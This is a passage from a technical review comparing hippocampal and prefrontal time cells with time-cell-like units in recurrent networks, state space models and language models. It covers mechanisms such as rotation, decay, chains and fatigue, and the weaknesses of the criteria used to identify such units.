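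Sharp peaks are harder to explain. The standard deviation of a curve divided by its peak time is √(k+1)/k, which is about 0.87 for k = 2. Cao and colleagues found that width grew by 0.14 seconds per second within single trials, which would require a k of about 50 if the width is a standard deviation. A larger k means comparing more traces. With evenly spaced rates, even k = 10 requires 11 traces, whose weights alternate in sign and add up to 1,024 in absolute size, so small random errors in the traces become large errors in the result. Howard, who advises readers to take the equations "seriously, but not literally", acknowledges this sensitivity to noise and suggests that inhibition between neurons may reduce it.

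The account also does not explain what makes the first population slow. Howard lists connections between neurons, slow glutamate receptors, and feedback between spikes and currents within a cell as possible causes. *Continuous Attractor Networks for Laplace Neural Manifolds* (2024) describes a model based on connections between neurons. If neurons are lined up by decay rate, at any moment the fast ones have gone quiet and the slow ones are still active, with an edge between them. The edge moves along the line as time passes. A second network holds a bump of activity at the same position, so each of its neurons fires when the bump reaches it. Connections between neurons maintain the edge, so single neurons do not need to be slow.

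The conversion from decays to peaks is linear, as *"What" x "When" working memory representations using Laplace Neural Manifolds* (2024) also notes, so it is close to a change of axes. In the linear recurrent networks of *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization*, the hidden units decay smoothly, and peaks appear only after a further set of linear weights. A researcher testing for time-cell-like units would find none in the hidden layer but would find them in the next, although that layer adds no new information. According to the conference abstract *Generation of scale-invariant sequential activity in recurrent neural circuits*, a network that generates scale-invariant sequences must have geometrically spaced eigenvalues (each a fixed multiple of the one before), and its eigenvectors (the patterns the eigenvalues belong to) must be shifted copies of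 one motif.

Lu and colleagues tested networks of decaying units on their three-stimulus task. The units had only real eigenvalues, so they could not rotate, and their decay rates were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, as in Howard's first population. These networks chose correctly 86.8 percent of the time, within about a point of the rotating version, but their units' peaks covered only about 2.5 of the 30 delay steps, compared with 13.5 for the rotating version. A network can therefore solve the task almost equally well with hardly any sequence among its hidden units. Lu and colleagues argue that the rotating units matter for producing the cascade. Testing whether they also matter for performance would require a task on which decaying units fail.

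### Fatigue, competition and chains

Other models produce sequences with nonlinear interactions between neurons. In *The Generation of Time in the Hippocampal Memory System*, Rolls and Mills (2019) begin with a model of ramping cells in the lateral entorhinal cortex. It has three networks, each with two groups of excitatory neurons. Inhibition allows only one group in each network to be active at a time. The connections within the active group weaken with use, so its firing gradually declines and it inhibits the other group less, until the other group takes over and the cycle repeats. The three networks recover at different speeds, so their cycles have different periods.

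All six groups send their output to 20 model hippocampal cells. These cells compete, so only those with the strongest input fire, and learning strengthens the connections that made them fire. Each cell comes to respond to one combination of active groups. With only two entorhinal networks, there are four such combinations, which four hippocampal cells can represent. Because each combination occurs at a particular moment of the cycle, the cells fire in sequence.

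The same combination of entorhinal inputs can recur, so hippocampal cells can fire more than once. In a simulation with fast recovery, different cells fired in sequence during the first 10 seconds. The sequence ran backward between 10 and 20 seconds, and an approximate version of it repeated twice over 100 seconds. Rolls and Mills compare this with the entorhinal cells that Tsao, Moser and colleagues recorded in foraging rats in 2018, some of which became active again later. Rolls and Mills also replaced the entorhinal activity with square, sine, triangular and sawtooth waves, and the hippocampal cells still produced forward and backward sequences. The competitive stage would therefore also work with input from rotating units like those in an SSM, so finding time cells in the hippocampus is weak evidence about which mechanism supplies their input.

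Fatigue can also move activity through a network directly. In *A computational model for preplay in the hippocampus*, active neurons tire, and the bump of activity shifts to less tired neighbors. If neighboring neurons in the network also have neighboring place fields, the time cells active during a treadmill run should have place fields close to the treadmill. According to the paper, the rat recordings of Pastalkova and colleagues show this for many cells. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from inspecting published data.

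The most intuitive mechanism is a chain, in which each group of neurons excites the next. *Thunderstruck* explains that chains can produce sequences with any desired timing but do not easily speed up or slow down a learned sequence. A fixed chain also cannot readily store more than one sequence. In other versions, the network learns the chain by strengthening connections between groups that fire one after the other, and one initial pulse is then enough to start the sequence.

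Networks with very different connections can produce the same heatmap, so a sequence of peaks does not imply that the units are connected in a chain. Rajan, Harvey and Tank (2016), in *Recurrent Network Models of Sequence Generation and Memory*, obtained sequences from networks with mostly random connections by modifying only a small fraction of them. The sequences resembled neural activity during decisions that rely on memory.

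Timing errors may help identify a chain. If each link adds an independent error of the same size, the standard deviation of peak times across trials grows with the square root of elapsed time, so a peak four times as late varies twice as much. If the links are identical, the width of a field on a single trial need not grow. The growing single-trial widths that Cao and colleagues found are therefore evidence against a chain of identical links, but a chain whose later links are slower could still produce them.

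### Persistent firing inside one neuron

A single neuron may be able to keep track of time without a network. Zomorodi and colleagues recorded from 98 neurons in slices from the CA1 region of the rat hippocampus. They blocked fast signals between neurons and added carbachol, a drug that imitates some effects of the neurotransmitter acetylcholine. They then injected a two-second pulse of current into each neuron and measured its firing for about 43 seconds afterward.

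Of the 98 neurons, 15 stopped firing within 30 seconds and 16 became so strongly depolarized that they could no longer produce normal spikes. The other 67 kept firing at a changing rate. An exponential decay best described 32 of them, with time constants between 1.1 and 49.3 seconds. The rate fell almost linearly in another 11, fell quickly and then slowly in 12, and peaked more than five seconds after the pulse in the remaining 12.

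So these isolated neurons produced shapes like those of temporal context cells, ramping cells and, in a few cases, time cells. The slow decays could be one source of the decaying cells that form the first population in Howard's account. But Howard's account places those cells in the entorhinal cortex, whereas these decays occurred in the region where researchers most often record time cells.

The experiment used a single pulse of fixed strength, so the late peaks are not evidence that neurons fire reliably at a particular moment. The results also varied with drug dose. Exponential decay occurred in 13 of 25 neurons at the lowest concentration but only 4 of 34 at the highest, and it is unclear which dose best matches an awake animal. Another limit is that the neurons came from rats only 14 to 24 days old.

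Zomorodi and colleagues also could not test whether the neurons respond linearly, which the Laplace account assumes. A linear neuron would respond to two pulses five seconds apart with the sum of its responses to each pulse alone. If the second pulse reset the neuron to the same starting rate, its firing would depend only on the time since the latest pulse. A population of such neurons could measure one interval but could not keep track of earlier events.

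### Observations that would separate the mechanisms

Researchers cannot identify the mechanism from peaks and ramps alone, but extending a recording or interfering with it reveals differences between mechanisms. The table gives the most useful observation for each mechanism.

| Mechanism | What determines when a unit peaks | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | starting angle and speed of turning | the peak returns at regular intervals if the delay is long enough |
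| Combined decays | decay rates of the traces that the unit combines | the peak occurs once, and doubling all the decay rates halves every peak time |
| Fatigue and competition | the combination of inputs active at that moment | sequences recur, sometimes backward, and silencing a cell lets a competitor take its place |
| Chain | position in the chain | silencing one link stops later peaks but leaves earlier ones |
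| Persistence in a single neuron | currents inside the cell | the curve survives when signals between neurons are blocked |

Recurrence is the easiest of these to check, because it requires only a longer recording. A half-turn unit in a 30-step delay would peak again 60 steps after its first peak, while a unit that combines decays would not. But recurrence would not distinguish rotation from the Rolls and Mills model, since both involve cycles. Most cells in the 2008 wheel experiment had smaller peaks at other times, which might reflect a cycle or extra firing. The intervals between a cell's peaks would have to be consistent across trials to support a cycle.

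Changes of speed give a different kind of test. *Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing* describes an experiment in which a colored cue signaled whether monkeys should produce an interval of 800 or 1,500 milliseconds, with the two kinds of trial mixed. Activity in part of the frontal cortex stretched or compressed to fit the interval, while neurons in the thalamus that send input to this area fired steadily at a level that depended on the cue.

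A linear system cannot use a steady input in this way. The review writes such a system as

τ dX/dt = MX + I

where X is the population's activity, M describes the connections, τ is a time constant and I is the input. A stronger I changes the level toward which activity moves, but M and τ alone set the speeds of rotation and decay. A sequence that stretches when only a steady input changes is therefore evidence against any linear mechanism with fixed weights, including rotation with fixed values of λ and the literal form of the Laplace account. Nonlinear networks can change speed with such an input, and so can a linear system if a chemical signal alters its effective connections.

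The shape of the population's activity is less informative. Ramps trace a straight path through the space of possible activity patterns, while sequences trace a strongly curved path that needs more dimensions. But according to the review, noise, nonlinearity and fluctuating inputs also affect estimates of the number of dimensions, so these estimates are a poor way to distinguish ramps from sequences.

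Interventions are more decisive, but they have to silence enough cells to disrupt the mechanism being tested. In Lu and colleagues' SSM, silencing one unit during the delay has no effect on the other units' values, because the units are independent. In a chain, silencing one unit should stop all the units that follow. But if each link of the chain contains dozens of neurons, silencing one neuron would barely change the sequence, and the neurons would look independent. The experimenter would have to silence a whole link, which in an animal means first identifying all the cells that fire at that point in the sequence.

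## Untrained networks as a baseline

Peaks can appear in an untrained network, since random weights also make the hidden state change from step to step. When Lin and colleagues also ran their tests on untrained networks, almost all the units qualified as time cells and none as ramping cells, in both the timing task and the memory task. They concluded that ramping units and the differences between tasks come from learning. Time-cell-like units seem to arise naturally in recurrent networks and need not indicate any calculation about time.

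### Why nearly every untrained unit passes

An LSTM usually starts with small random weights, which put each of its gates near 0.5. The network therefore loses about half of every stored value at each step. After the stimulus ends, each unit's activity decays toward a resting level and has nearly reached it after ten steps.

Suppose one unit's output is 0.201 at the start of a 40-step delay and 0.200 at rest, and the remaining gap halves at each step. The unit is almost constant, yet it passes every part of the time cell test:

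1. Range scaling turns 0.201 into 1 and 0.200 into 0, so the tuning curve reads 1, ½, ¼ and so on. Its average is 0.05 and its temporal information is 0.17 bits.
2. Odd and even trials give identical curves, so their correlation is 1.
3. Shuffling the 5,000 trials leaves a nearly flat average, typically within 0.003 of 0.05 at every step. Its temporal information is about 0.0001 bits, more than a thousand times below the real score.

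The same unit fails the ramp test. Its correlation with a straight line is −0.46, because its activity drops steeply and then stays flat. To reach the cutoff over 40 steps, a decaying unit would have to keep about 90 percent of its value at each step, which gates near 0.5 do not allow. This probably explains why Lin and colleagues found no ramping units before training. It also suggests that training could create them by making units change more slowly, which is necessary both for remembering an item for 40 steps and for estimating a reward 40 steps away. However, slow units do not have to ramp, and those in the separate policy pathway mostly oscillated.

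### Making the test harder

Adding noise is the most direct remedy, but it works only if the number of trials is also reduced. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 affects each reading of the example unit, averaging over 5,000 trials reduces it to 0.00007, and the drift of 0.001 is still easy to detect. With 30 trials, the remaining noise is about 0.0009 at every step, which is enough to hide the drift. It also matters where the noise is added, because noise in the recorded values simulates imperfect measurement, while noise in the hidden state affects later steps and may make a network fail at a task it learned without noise.

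An amplitude threshold like the one Bigus and colleagues used for mouse neurons would exclude the example unit. But the size of a network unit's activity is a poor measure of its importance, because the next layer can multiply a small signal by a large weight. A fairer threshold would apply to the change in the unit's activity multiplied by its outgoing weights.

A third remedy is to change the comparison curves. Shifting every trial separately flattens the average. Researchers could instead break the average curve into waves of different frequencies, shift each wave by a random amount without changing its size, and add the waves up again. The resulting curves are as smooth as the original, and the unit passes only if its activity is unusually concentrated. An oscillation that completes whole cycles within the delay could not pass, because the procedure would change only its starting point.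 The decaying unit would still pass, because its activity is concentrated in the first few steps. Excluding it requires another rule, such as Cao and colleagues' practice of dropping cells that peak near either end of the delay.

Researchers can report how many more units pass after training than before, using the same starting weights and the same trials. Under Lin and colleagues' criteria, this comparison can't show much of an increase in time-cell-like units, because nearly all units already qualify before training. It is informative for ramping units, because none qualify before training. An untrained baseline is therefore useful only with criteria that most untrained units fail.

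### Starting weights in a state space model

The choice of starting weights makes a large difference in state space models. HiPPO (high-order polynomial projection operators) initialization sets them so that the hidden state holds the coefficients of a smooth curve fitted to the recent input. A readout can use these coefficients to approximately reconstruct the recent input and its timing. In the version Lu and colleagues used, each unit rotates at its own speed, ranging from very fast to slow.

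They compared this version with eight other sets of starting weights, using ten networks for each. The table gives accuracy on the three-stimulus task after training and how many of the 30 delay steps the units' peaks covered.

| Starting weights | Accuracy (%) | Steps covered before training | Steps covered after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiPPO | 88.1 | 13.7 | 13.5 |
| S4D-Inv, a formula approximating HiPPO's rotation speeds | 88.7 | 13.5 | 13.1 |
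| S4D-Lin, evenly spaced speeds | 85.8 | 14.6 | 16.4 |
| Evenly spaced speeds over HiPPO's range | 65.6 | 21.0 | 8.5 |
| Decay without rotation | 86.8 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Random complex numbers | 86.9 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The HiPPO networks had sequences before training and kept them. The networks with random starting weights had none before or after training, although they solved the task almost equally well. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this may mean the task is too easy to require efficient compression of the past.

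Covering the delay with peaks does not guarantee good performance either. The networks with the highest coverage before training were the least accurate after it, and their accuracy varied widely (a standard deviation of 12.5 points). The range of the speeds is a likelier cause than their even spacing, which Lu and colleagues blame, because S4D-Lin also spaces them evenly and did much better. HiPPO's range extends to very high speeds, so spreading 50 units evenly over it leaves few slow enough to carry information across a delay.

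In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues tested whether the starting weights already held usable information by freezing the recurrent and input weights at their starting values and training only the readout. The HiPPO networks chose correctly 50.4 percent of the time and the randomly initialized ones 34.1 percent, while guessing would give 33.3 percent. A simple readout could therefore get information about the durations from the untrained HiPPO state, but practically none from the random state. The HiPPO result was still less than a third of the way from guessing to the accuracy of the fully trained networks, so most of the improvement over guessing depended on training the recurrent and input weights.

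Training changed the input weights of the HiPPO networks much more than their recurrent weights. The recurrent weights changed by about 9 percent of their original size, compared with 115 percent in the randomly initialized networks. The input weights changed by roughly their own size in both. Lu and colleagues conclude that learning uses an existing set of rotations and adapts how information enters and leaves it.

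The rotations were also easier to reuse. When Lu and colleagues lengthened the delay from 30 to 100 steps, accuracy dropped, but retraining only the readout restored part of the lost accuracy in the HiPPO networks, though not in an LSTM. At delays of 175 steps or more, the accuracy of the randomly initialized networks fell to chance and did not recover.

Random weights made nearly every LSTM unit time-cell-like, but this does not necessarily contradict the SSM results, because the two studies measured different things. Lin and colleagues counted units with a repeatable curve, while Lu and colleagues measured how many steps the peaks covered in their untrained networks. A network whose units all settled within ten steps would score close to 100 percent on the first measure and very low on the second, because its units would peak at the beginning or end of the delay.

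### Spatial cells in random image networks

Neuroscientists also identify other types of cell by their tuning, and the same problem arises there. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, examined networks built to recognize objects in photographs. They placed a simulated animal at 289 points in a virtual laboratory, turned it in 24 directions at each point, and gave the networks its view. They then applied criteria from neuroscience to every unit in the layers they studied.

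Many units met the criteria for place cells. Others met those for border cells, which fire near a wall, or head-direction cells, which fire when the animal faces a certain way. Most units responded to more than one of these variables. Such units also appeared in networks with random weights, which had not been trained to recognize objects. Luo and colleagues argue that spatial cells may be inevitable in any sufficiently complex system. They also report that location could still be decoded without the units that looked most spatial.

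The likely reason is that neighboring positions give similar images, and a network with random weights usually gives similar outputs for similar images. A unit's activity therefore varies smoothly across the floor and is often high in one region and low elsewhere, much as an untrained LSTM's activity varies smoothly through a delay.

Three eLife reviewers, whose comments appear with *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, found the result interesting but thought its conclusions went too far. The first suspected that distinctive features on the walls of the virtual room made the task easy by identifying each location. This reviewer also pointed out that spatial cells in rodents persist in the dark, where a network driven only by images should lose its tuning. The second asked why grid cells, which fire at many regularly spaced locations, did not appear in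 the analysis.

The third reviewer raised the most detailed objections. Most of the tuned units depended on the direction of view, while many hippocampal neurons do not. The supposed border cells seemed to respond to a wall seen from a particular angle, and the criteria for place cells looked less strict than those in common use. More fundamentally, the reviewer argued that researchers who find a control would also have to show that recorded neurons are quantitatively no better tuned than the control. The reviewer added that names such as "place cell" describe when a neuron fires and need not imply anything about its purpose.

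Luo and colleagues replied that they had intended a "cautionary tale" and had not proposed a model of the brain. They argued that anyone who claims a special role for a type of cell should first test the claim against networks like theirs. They planned to blur the images to match rodent vision and to vary the environment, but had not yet revised the version that accompanies these reviews.

The third reviewer's point also limits what we can conclude from Lin and colleagues' untrained networks. Their result shows that the criteria admit units that nobody would call a clock, but it doesn't show that recorded time cells are equally uninformative. Many animal studies apply stricter rules, which would exclude the nearly constant unit described above.

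### Firing sequences before experience

If brains also produce sequences before they have learned a task, an untrained network that does so may resemble them in a way that a trained network without sequences does not. Lu and colleagues make this argument and cite experiments on brain organoids, small pieces of tissue grown from stem cells. Organoids develop many of a brain's cell types and some of its layered structure, but they have no connection to any sense organ.

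In *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues placed slices of organoids on chips with 26,400 recording sites and observed spontaneous bursts of activity lasting several hundred milliseconds. In the eight human organoids, an average of 28 percent of units fired at least twice in every burst. These "backbone" units fired in much the same order from one burst to the next.

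One published figure sorts the units separately for each burst, which would produce a band in any data. The evidence for a sequence comes from plots that keep the units in the same order across bursts, and from two controls. The order disappeared when van der Molen and colleagues randomized the spikes while preserving the average rate of each unit and the rate of the whole population. They also recorded from flat cultures of separated mouse neurons, which reconnect without the normal structure of a developing brain. These cultures produced bursts but no consistent sequences, while slices from newborn mice produced both.

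So living neurons do not form sequences under all conditions. The structure that development gives the tissue seems to matter, as the choice of starting weights does in an SSM. But the organoid sequences differ from those of time cells in important ways. They last a fraction of a second, and the researchers measured time from the peak of a spontaneous burst because there was no outside event to measure from. UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions for understanding the world* (2025), goes considerably further, but a repeated firing order is not evidence of such instructions.

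Recordings from adult patients show something similar. *Backbone spiking sequence as a basis for preplay, replay, and default states* (Vaz, Wittig and colleagues, 2023) reports recordings from the temporal cortex of six people during two minutes of rest and then a 40-minute session in which they learned pairs of words. The average firing order at rest persisted through learning, recall and arithmetic. About 68 percent of the neurons kept a stable position in the order, and 16 percent varied enough to count as flexible. Removing individual neurons from the analysis suggested that the flexible ones helped distinguish one memory from another. These sequences existed before the task, but the patients were adults whose brains had already been shaped by experience.

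Preplay is the comparable finding in the hippocampus. Dragoi and Tonegawa recorded rats before, during and after their first run along a new track. According to the review *The content of hippocampal “replay”*, many bursts of activity before the run already seemed to follow the order in which the neurons would later represent the track. *Learning to predict future locations with internally generated theta sequences* (2023) calls the idea of preconfigured sequences controversial, although its own model relies on sequences that the hippocampus generates internally.

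In simulations, preplay does not require a pre-existing map. In *Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay*, the neurons form random clusters with strong internal connections, and simple signals from landmarks are enough to produce place fields. Preplay was best when the clusters were distinct but still overlapped. *Effective computations for hippocampal place cell phenomena in sparse untrained random networks* reports that a random network with fixed connections reproduces many features of place cells, provided that inhibition keeps most neurons quiet. The weights in these models are random, but the clusters and the inhibition were chosen deliberately, so the models are closer to the HiPPO networks than to an LSTM with arbitrary weights.

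Other evidence points to learning. *Hippocampal neurons wait their turn* (Gao and Davison, 2014) describes an experiment by Modi and colleagues in which ordered sequences emerged in the hippocampus as mice learned to respond to an event after a delay. Bigus and colleagues found time cells "from the first moments of training", but new fields also formed and the fields became more informative with experience. The mice were more like a partly trained network than an untrained one, since they had already lived for some time and had only this task to learn.

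### Weak criteria or a real resemblance

Each reading of the untrained results fits some of the evidence. Lin and colleagues' result mainly shows that the criteria were weak. Nearly every unit passed, which follows from the arithmetic without any assumption about the brain. Passing is not evidence that those units match preconfigured neurons, because even an almost constant unit can pass.

The SSM result supports the second reading better, because sequences appeared with only some starting weights, just as they appeared in organoids but not in flat cultures. But even the untrained networks were partly designed. Engineers chose the HiPPO weights so that the network would retain its recent history, and that choice did much of what training would otherwise do. Lu and colleagues suggest that evolution might have played a similar role in brains. The organoids are consistent with that idea, but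 they do not favor HiPPO over other structures that produce sequences, such as random clusters.

A stricter comparison would order a network's units by their peaks before training and keep the same order after training. If the sequence survived, learning would be using an existing sequence, as preplay implies for the hippocampus. Otherwise, the network would have kept only its range of speeds. Reordering seems more likely in Lu and colleagues' HiPPO networks, because the input weights help set the angle at which each unit begins the delay, and training changed those weights by about as much as their own size.

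## Comparing network activity with recorded neurons

A hidden unit that peaks at step 12 of a 40-step delay corresponds to a hippocampal cell that peaks 2.4 seconds into an 8-second delay only if one step represents 0.2 seconds. Most of these networks don't specify how long a step lasts. Before comparing a network with recordings, researchers have to put both on the same time axis and decide which properties of time cells to look for.

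### Steps and seconds

Lu and colleagues start from an equation in continuous time and divide it into steps of length Δt. If Δt became ten times longer and every rotation ten times slower, each unit would still turn by the same angle per step, so the same network could represent a delay of 30 milliseconds or 30 seconds. In *Predictive sequence learning in the hippocampal formation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) state that their recurrent network has no physical time scale, and they let one step represent the time a signal takes to travel between two parts of the brain. The *SpikingGamma* network does have steps of a set length, and receives recordings of spoken digits in 250 steps of 3.6 milliseconds, or 0.9 seconds per recording.

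Some properties don't depend on the unit of time, so they can be compared even if the length of a step is unknown. If the fields of time cells widen by 0.14 seconds for each second of delay, they also widen by 0.14 steps for each step, because the rate is a ratio of two times. The exponent that Cao and colleagues used to describe how peak times thin out is also independent of the unit. Decay constants, the time of the earliest peak and the minimum width of a field do depend on it, so a match on any of these means little unless there is an independent reason to give the step a particular length.

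The time axis also needs a starting point. Heldman and colleagues had head-fixed mice run 180 centimeters through a gray virtual corridor after a brief visual cue, then lick for water near the end. The mice started running 1.15 seconds after the cue on average, and the gap varied between trials. The researchers found firing fields in 4.4 percent of neurons when they aligned the recordings to the cue, and in 9.5 percent when they aligned the same recordings to the start of running. A network's delay starts at a known step, so this kind of variation doesn't blur its tuning curves.

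### Years and horizons in language models

Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), so the closest thing they have to elapsed time is position in the text. But a unit can also respond to time as a topic. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) looked for such units in ten open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model every number from 1525 to 2524, once after "Year" and once after "Number", and recorded the neurons in its feed-forward layers (which process each token separately) at the last digit.

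A neuron counted as year-preferring if the average difference in its activity between the two versions exceeded two standard deviations and was highly significant, and if it was more active after "Year" for over 95 percent of the numbers. In most models, between 0.67 and 1.71 percent of neurons passed. In several models, the average activity of the 1,000 most selective neurons was lowest near a particular year and rose for years further in the past or future. In the best-fitting layer of the largest Qwen model, the logarithm of the distance from 2025 explained 76 percent of the variance for past years.

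These neurons are tuned to time in a sense unrelated to time cells. Each prompt contains a single year, and no time elapses during the measurement. The selection rule requires only that activity be higher when the digits follow "Year", not that it vary from one year to another. The average response also has a trough at its preferred point, where a time cell has a peak.

*Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, 2026) examined duration as a topic of text. Seven language models read scenarios that involved planning over periods from one day to 500 years. Gupta and Shenk trained a classifier to tell short horizons from long ones and measured how far each prompt lay along the direction the classifier learned. This distance grew roughly with the logarithm of the horizon, with an average fit (R²) above 0.9 in every model.

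Both papers relate their results to the Weber–Fechner law, which holds that perceived magnitude grows with the logarithm of physical magnitude. Cao and colleagues also apply this law to time cells. But the three logarithms describe different quantities: seconds since a rat broke a laser beam, the distance between a calendar year and 2025, and the length of a plan. To look for time-cell-like units in a language model, researchers would have to feed it a long stretch of uninformative text and record each unit's activity at every token.

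### Widths and peak times in the brain

The best-established property of time cells is that later fields are wider. In Cao and colleagues' rat recordings, peak time explained only about a quarter of the variation in width, so many individual cells don't fit the trend. The slope of width against peak time was 0.14, but it fell to 0.08 when the researchers fitted a skewed curve instead of a symmetrical bell curve. The prefrontal recordings that Voelker and Eliasmith used as their benchmark had a slope of 0.18, which trial averaging may have inflated.

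Peaks also crowd toward the start of the delay. Cao and colleagues analyzed 131 cells, and 63 of them peaked in the first two of its eight seconds. If the peaks were evenly spaced between half a second and eight seconds, half would fall in those first two seconds on a logarithmic scale, and a fifth would on a linear scale. The rats moved more in those two seconds, so the crowding could have been a side effect of behavior. To check this, the researchers analyzed the early and late cells separately, and the peaks were still unevenly distributed within each group.

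The event that starts an interval can change how cells' peak times crowd together. Omer and colleagues recorded from bats that had just landed on one of three balls. More cells peaked early at the ball where a second bat was already hanging than at the other two. When the researchers removed the second bat from the room, the distribution of peak times became more like those at the other balls. A network's delay usually begins with a bare on-off signal, so if its peaks crowd differently from those of recorded neurons, the reason might be the simple task rather than a different mechanism.

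### Context and learning

Of the 190 time cells in the bats, 123 were tuned to time at only one of the three balls. The remaining 67 were tuned at two or three and tended to keep the same preferred time. Among the 44 cells tuned at both of the balls the bats flew out to, 27 (61 percent) had preferred times within a second of each other, compared with 22 to 35 percent expected by chance. A hippocampal population therefore contains both cells whose timing depends on context and cells whose timing does not, so a network with only one kind of unit matches only part of it.

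Learning also changes the tuning. Bigus and colleagues imaged mice at four points in a training program. On the first day, 21 percent of the time cells were already active on the first trial. As training went on, fields appeared in earlier trials and became narrower, and fewer cells had multiple fields. The share of fields that drifted during a session fell from 27.9 to 10.2 percent. Stable fields also narrowed, so the narrowing wasn't just a result of less drift. The researchers could measure only relative widths because their calcium marker responds slowly.

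Task demands can change how similar two sequences are, as seen in the same mice. Early in training, the mice could treat two kinds of trial alike, since both ended in a reward if they licked after the second odor. By the end of this stage, the same cells tended to fire at corresponding phases of both trials, such as the start of the second odor. The researchers then added unrewarded trials, so the mice had to pay attention to how long the odors lasted. Cells tended to lose their field in one of the two trial types, and the sequences diverged soon after the odors did.

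Learning may affect the representation of time differently across brain regions. *Time encoding migrates from prefrontal cortex to dorsal striatum during learning* reports that, in rats that had to time their own responses, this representation weakened over the first session in the medial prefrontal cortex but not in the striatum.

Comparing networks with these results would require recordings at several stages of training, which is easy to do, but the published comparisons mostly use two points, before and after training. The coverage score that Lu and colleagues calculated at those two points would also not reflect any narrowing.

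### When the delay changes

If a delay doubles, a cell that peaked halfway through could peak after the same number of seconds as before, stretch its response so that it still peaks halfway, or change its tuning altogether. Researchers have recorded examples of all three.

*Stable sequential dynamics in prefrontal cortex represents subjective estimation of time* gives the clearest evidence that neural sequences stretch with the interval. Rats had to hold their nose in a hole for at least 1.5 seconds and got more water for holding longer. They chose when to leave, so the length of the hold varied from trial to trial. Cells active in the middle of the hold fired at a fairly constant fraction of it. A cell that fired halfway through a two-second hold would fire about two seconds into a four-second one. The sequence must therefore have changed speed within a session, not only over days of practice.

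These sequences were also unusually stable. Across sessions 2 to 16 days apart, around 70 percent of the cells active during the hold kept that role, and more than 70 percent of those still fired at the same fraction of the hold, so about half kept both. Fewer than 30 percent of the cells that marked the start or end of the hold kept their role. The paper contrasts these stable sequences with those in the hippocampus, which change considerably from session to session.

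The bats also decided when to leave, staying on a ball for a median of 7.4 seconds, but their hippocampal time cells tracked elapsed seconds. The median correlation between a cell's tuning on short and long trials was 0.73. Earlier rodent studies that changed the delay in blocks found that hippocampal cells shifted their preferred times, and Omer and colleagues point to this difference in design. Lu and colleagues also cite a mouse experiment by Taxidis and colleagues, in which hippocampal sequences reorganized when the delay became longer.

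The rat and bat recordings differ in species and task as well as brain region, so they don't establish that activity stretches with duration in the prefrontal cortex but not in the hippocampus. The rats got more reward for holding longer, while the bats had no need to time their stay. A single animal may also have both types of cell. *Medium Spiny Neurons Mediate Timing Perception in Coordination with Prefrontal Neurons* uses separate labels, "absolute coding" and "scalar coding", for neurons recorded in monkeys during timing tasks.

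Networks can also stretch their sequences when their task requires it, as Bi and Zhou's did when they had to produce a longer interval. In a different test, Lu and colleagues trained their state space model with 30-step delays, froze its weights and then gave it delays of up to 200 steps, with 100 steps as their main example. The heatmap again showed a band across the whole delay. A caption describes the sequence as "stretched", but the units did not keep their order, and the researchers had re-sorted them.

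These units cannot stretch because, with frozen weights, each one still turns by the same angle per step. The first 30 steps of the first long delay must therefore look the same as the old delay. If a unit that turns 6 degrees per step and used to peak at step 15 could stretch, its peak would move to step 50. Instead, it peaks at step 15 and again at step 75. If the two peaks are almost equally high, tiny differences determine which one sets the unit's row in the new heatmap.

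A slower unit's label can change with the length of the delay. A unit that turns 3 degrees per step and starts at its lowest point rises throughout a 30-step delay, so it counts as ramping. In a 100-step delay, it peaks at step 60 and then falls, so it counts as time-cell-like. The longer band contains many such units, and their change of label does not reflect new learning.

Lu and colleagues liken the change of order to hippocampal remapping. The bats' time cells, which kept firing at the same number of seconds into the delay when its length changed, are a closer match. Plotting only the first 30 steps of the long delay, with the rows in their order from the short delay, would show which comparison is right. The short-delay sequence should reappear in the network, whereas cells that remap should change their firing even in the part that the two delays share. The network also had no chance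 to adapt its dynamics to the new delay, while animals usually get many trials at each length.

### Time or distance

An animal running at a steady speed covers distance in proportion to time, so a cell that fires after four seconds might be tracking distance instead. Kraus and colleagues separated time from distance in 2013 by running rats on a treadmill at speeds that varied from run to run between 35 and 49 centimeters per second. In some sessions every run lasted the same time, and in others every run covered the same distance. Abramson, Kraus and colleagues reanalyzed the data by session type in *Flexible coding of time or distance in hippocampal cells* (2023).

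For each run, the researchers found when the cell's main burst of firing began. They then compared how much this starting point varied across runs in time and in distance. If it varied less in time, they labeled the cell a time cell, and otherwise a distance cell. In the fixed-time sessions, 159 of 235 cells (68 percent) were time cells. In the fixed-distance sessions, 298 of 444 (67 percent) were distance cells. The pattern was significant in five of the six rats, and it disappeared when the researchers randomly reassigned the session types.

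Any single cell's label is much less certain. A perfect distance cell that fires after 168 centimeters would fire at 4.8 seconds on the slowest run and 3.4 on the fastest. If the speeds were evenly spread, its firing time would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 seconds. In a separate treadmill experiment by Cao and colleagues, fields shifted between trials by a median of 0.69 seconds even though the rats ran for a fixed time, so ordinary variability could easily hide the difference between a distance cell and a time cell. The method also has no category for cells that track neither time nor distance.

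Another possibility is that the cells were tracking progress toward the reward at the end of each run. Abramson and colleagues point out that elapsed time predicts that reward in fixed-time sessions, and distance predicts it in fixed-distance sessions. Reward tracking would fit the evidence from trained agents that estimating future reward shapes temporal tuning. In other experiments, both time and distance influence some of the same cells. Heldman and colleagues found that, among mouse neurons with firing fields, time significantly influenced 54 percent, distance 56 percent and both 42 percent.

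Few network studies have tested whether units track time or distance, although the lap-counting task of Lu and colleagues is suited to it. Each lap takes 10 to 60 running steps and can contain up to two pauses of up to 25 steps, during which the network receives no input. During a pause, the activity of a unit that tracks time would keep changing, while that of a unit that tracks distance would not. Lu and colleagues added the pauses to stop the network from timing the laps and did not use them to classify units. Most units should turn out to track time, because a rotating unit has to keep rotating when its input is zero.

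### How many units are tuned

Lin and colleagues noted that networks have a much higher share of tuned units than brains do when researchers apply the same criteria to both. In the state space model, between 62 and 83 percent of units were tuned in some way, depending on how many had both labels. Time cells made up between 25 and 59 percent of cells in the hippocampal recordings of Cao and colleagues, Omer and colleagues, and Bigus and colleagues, but each study used different criteria to identify them.

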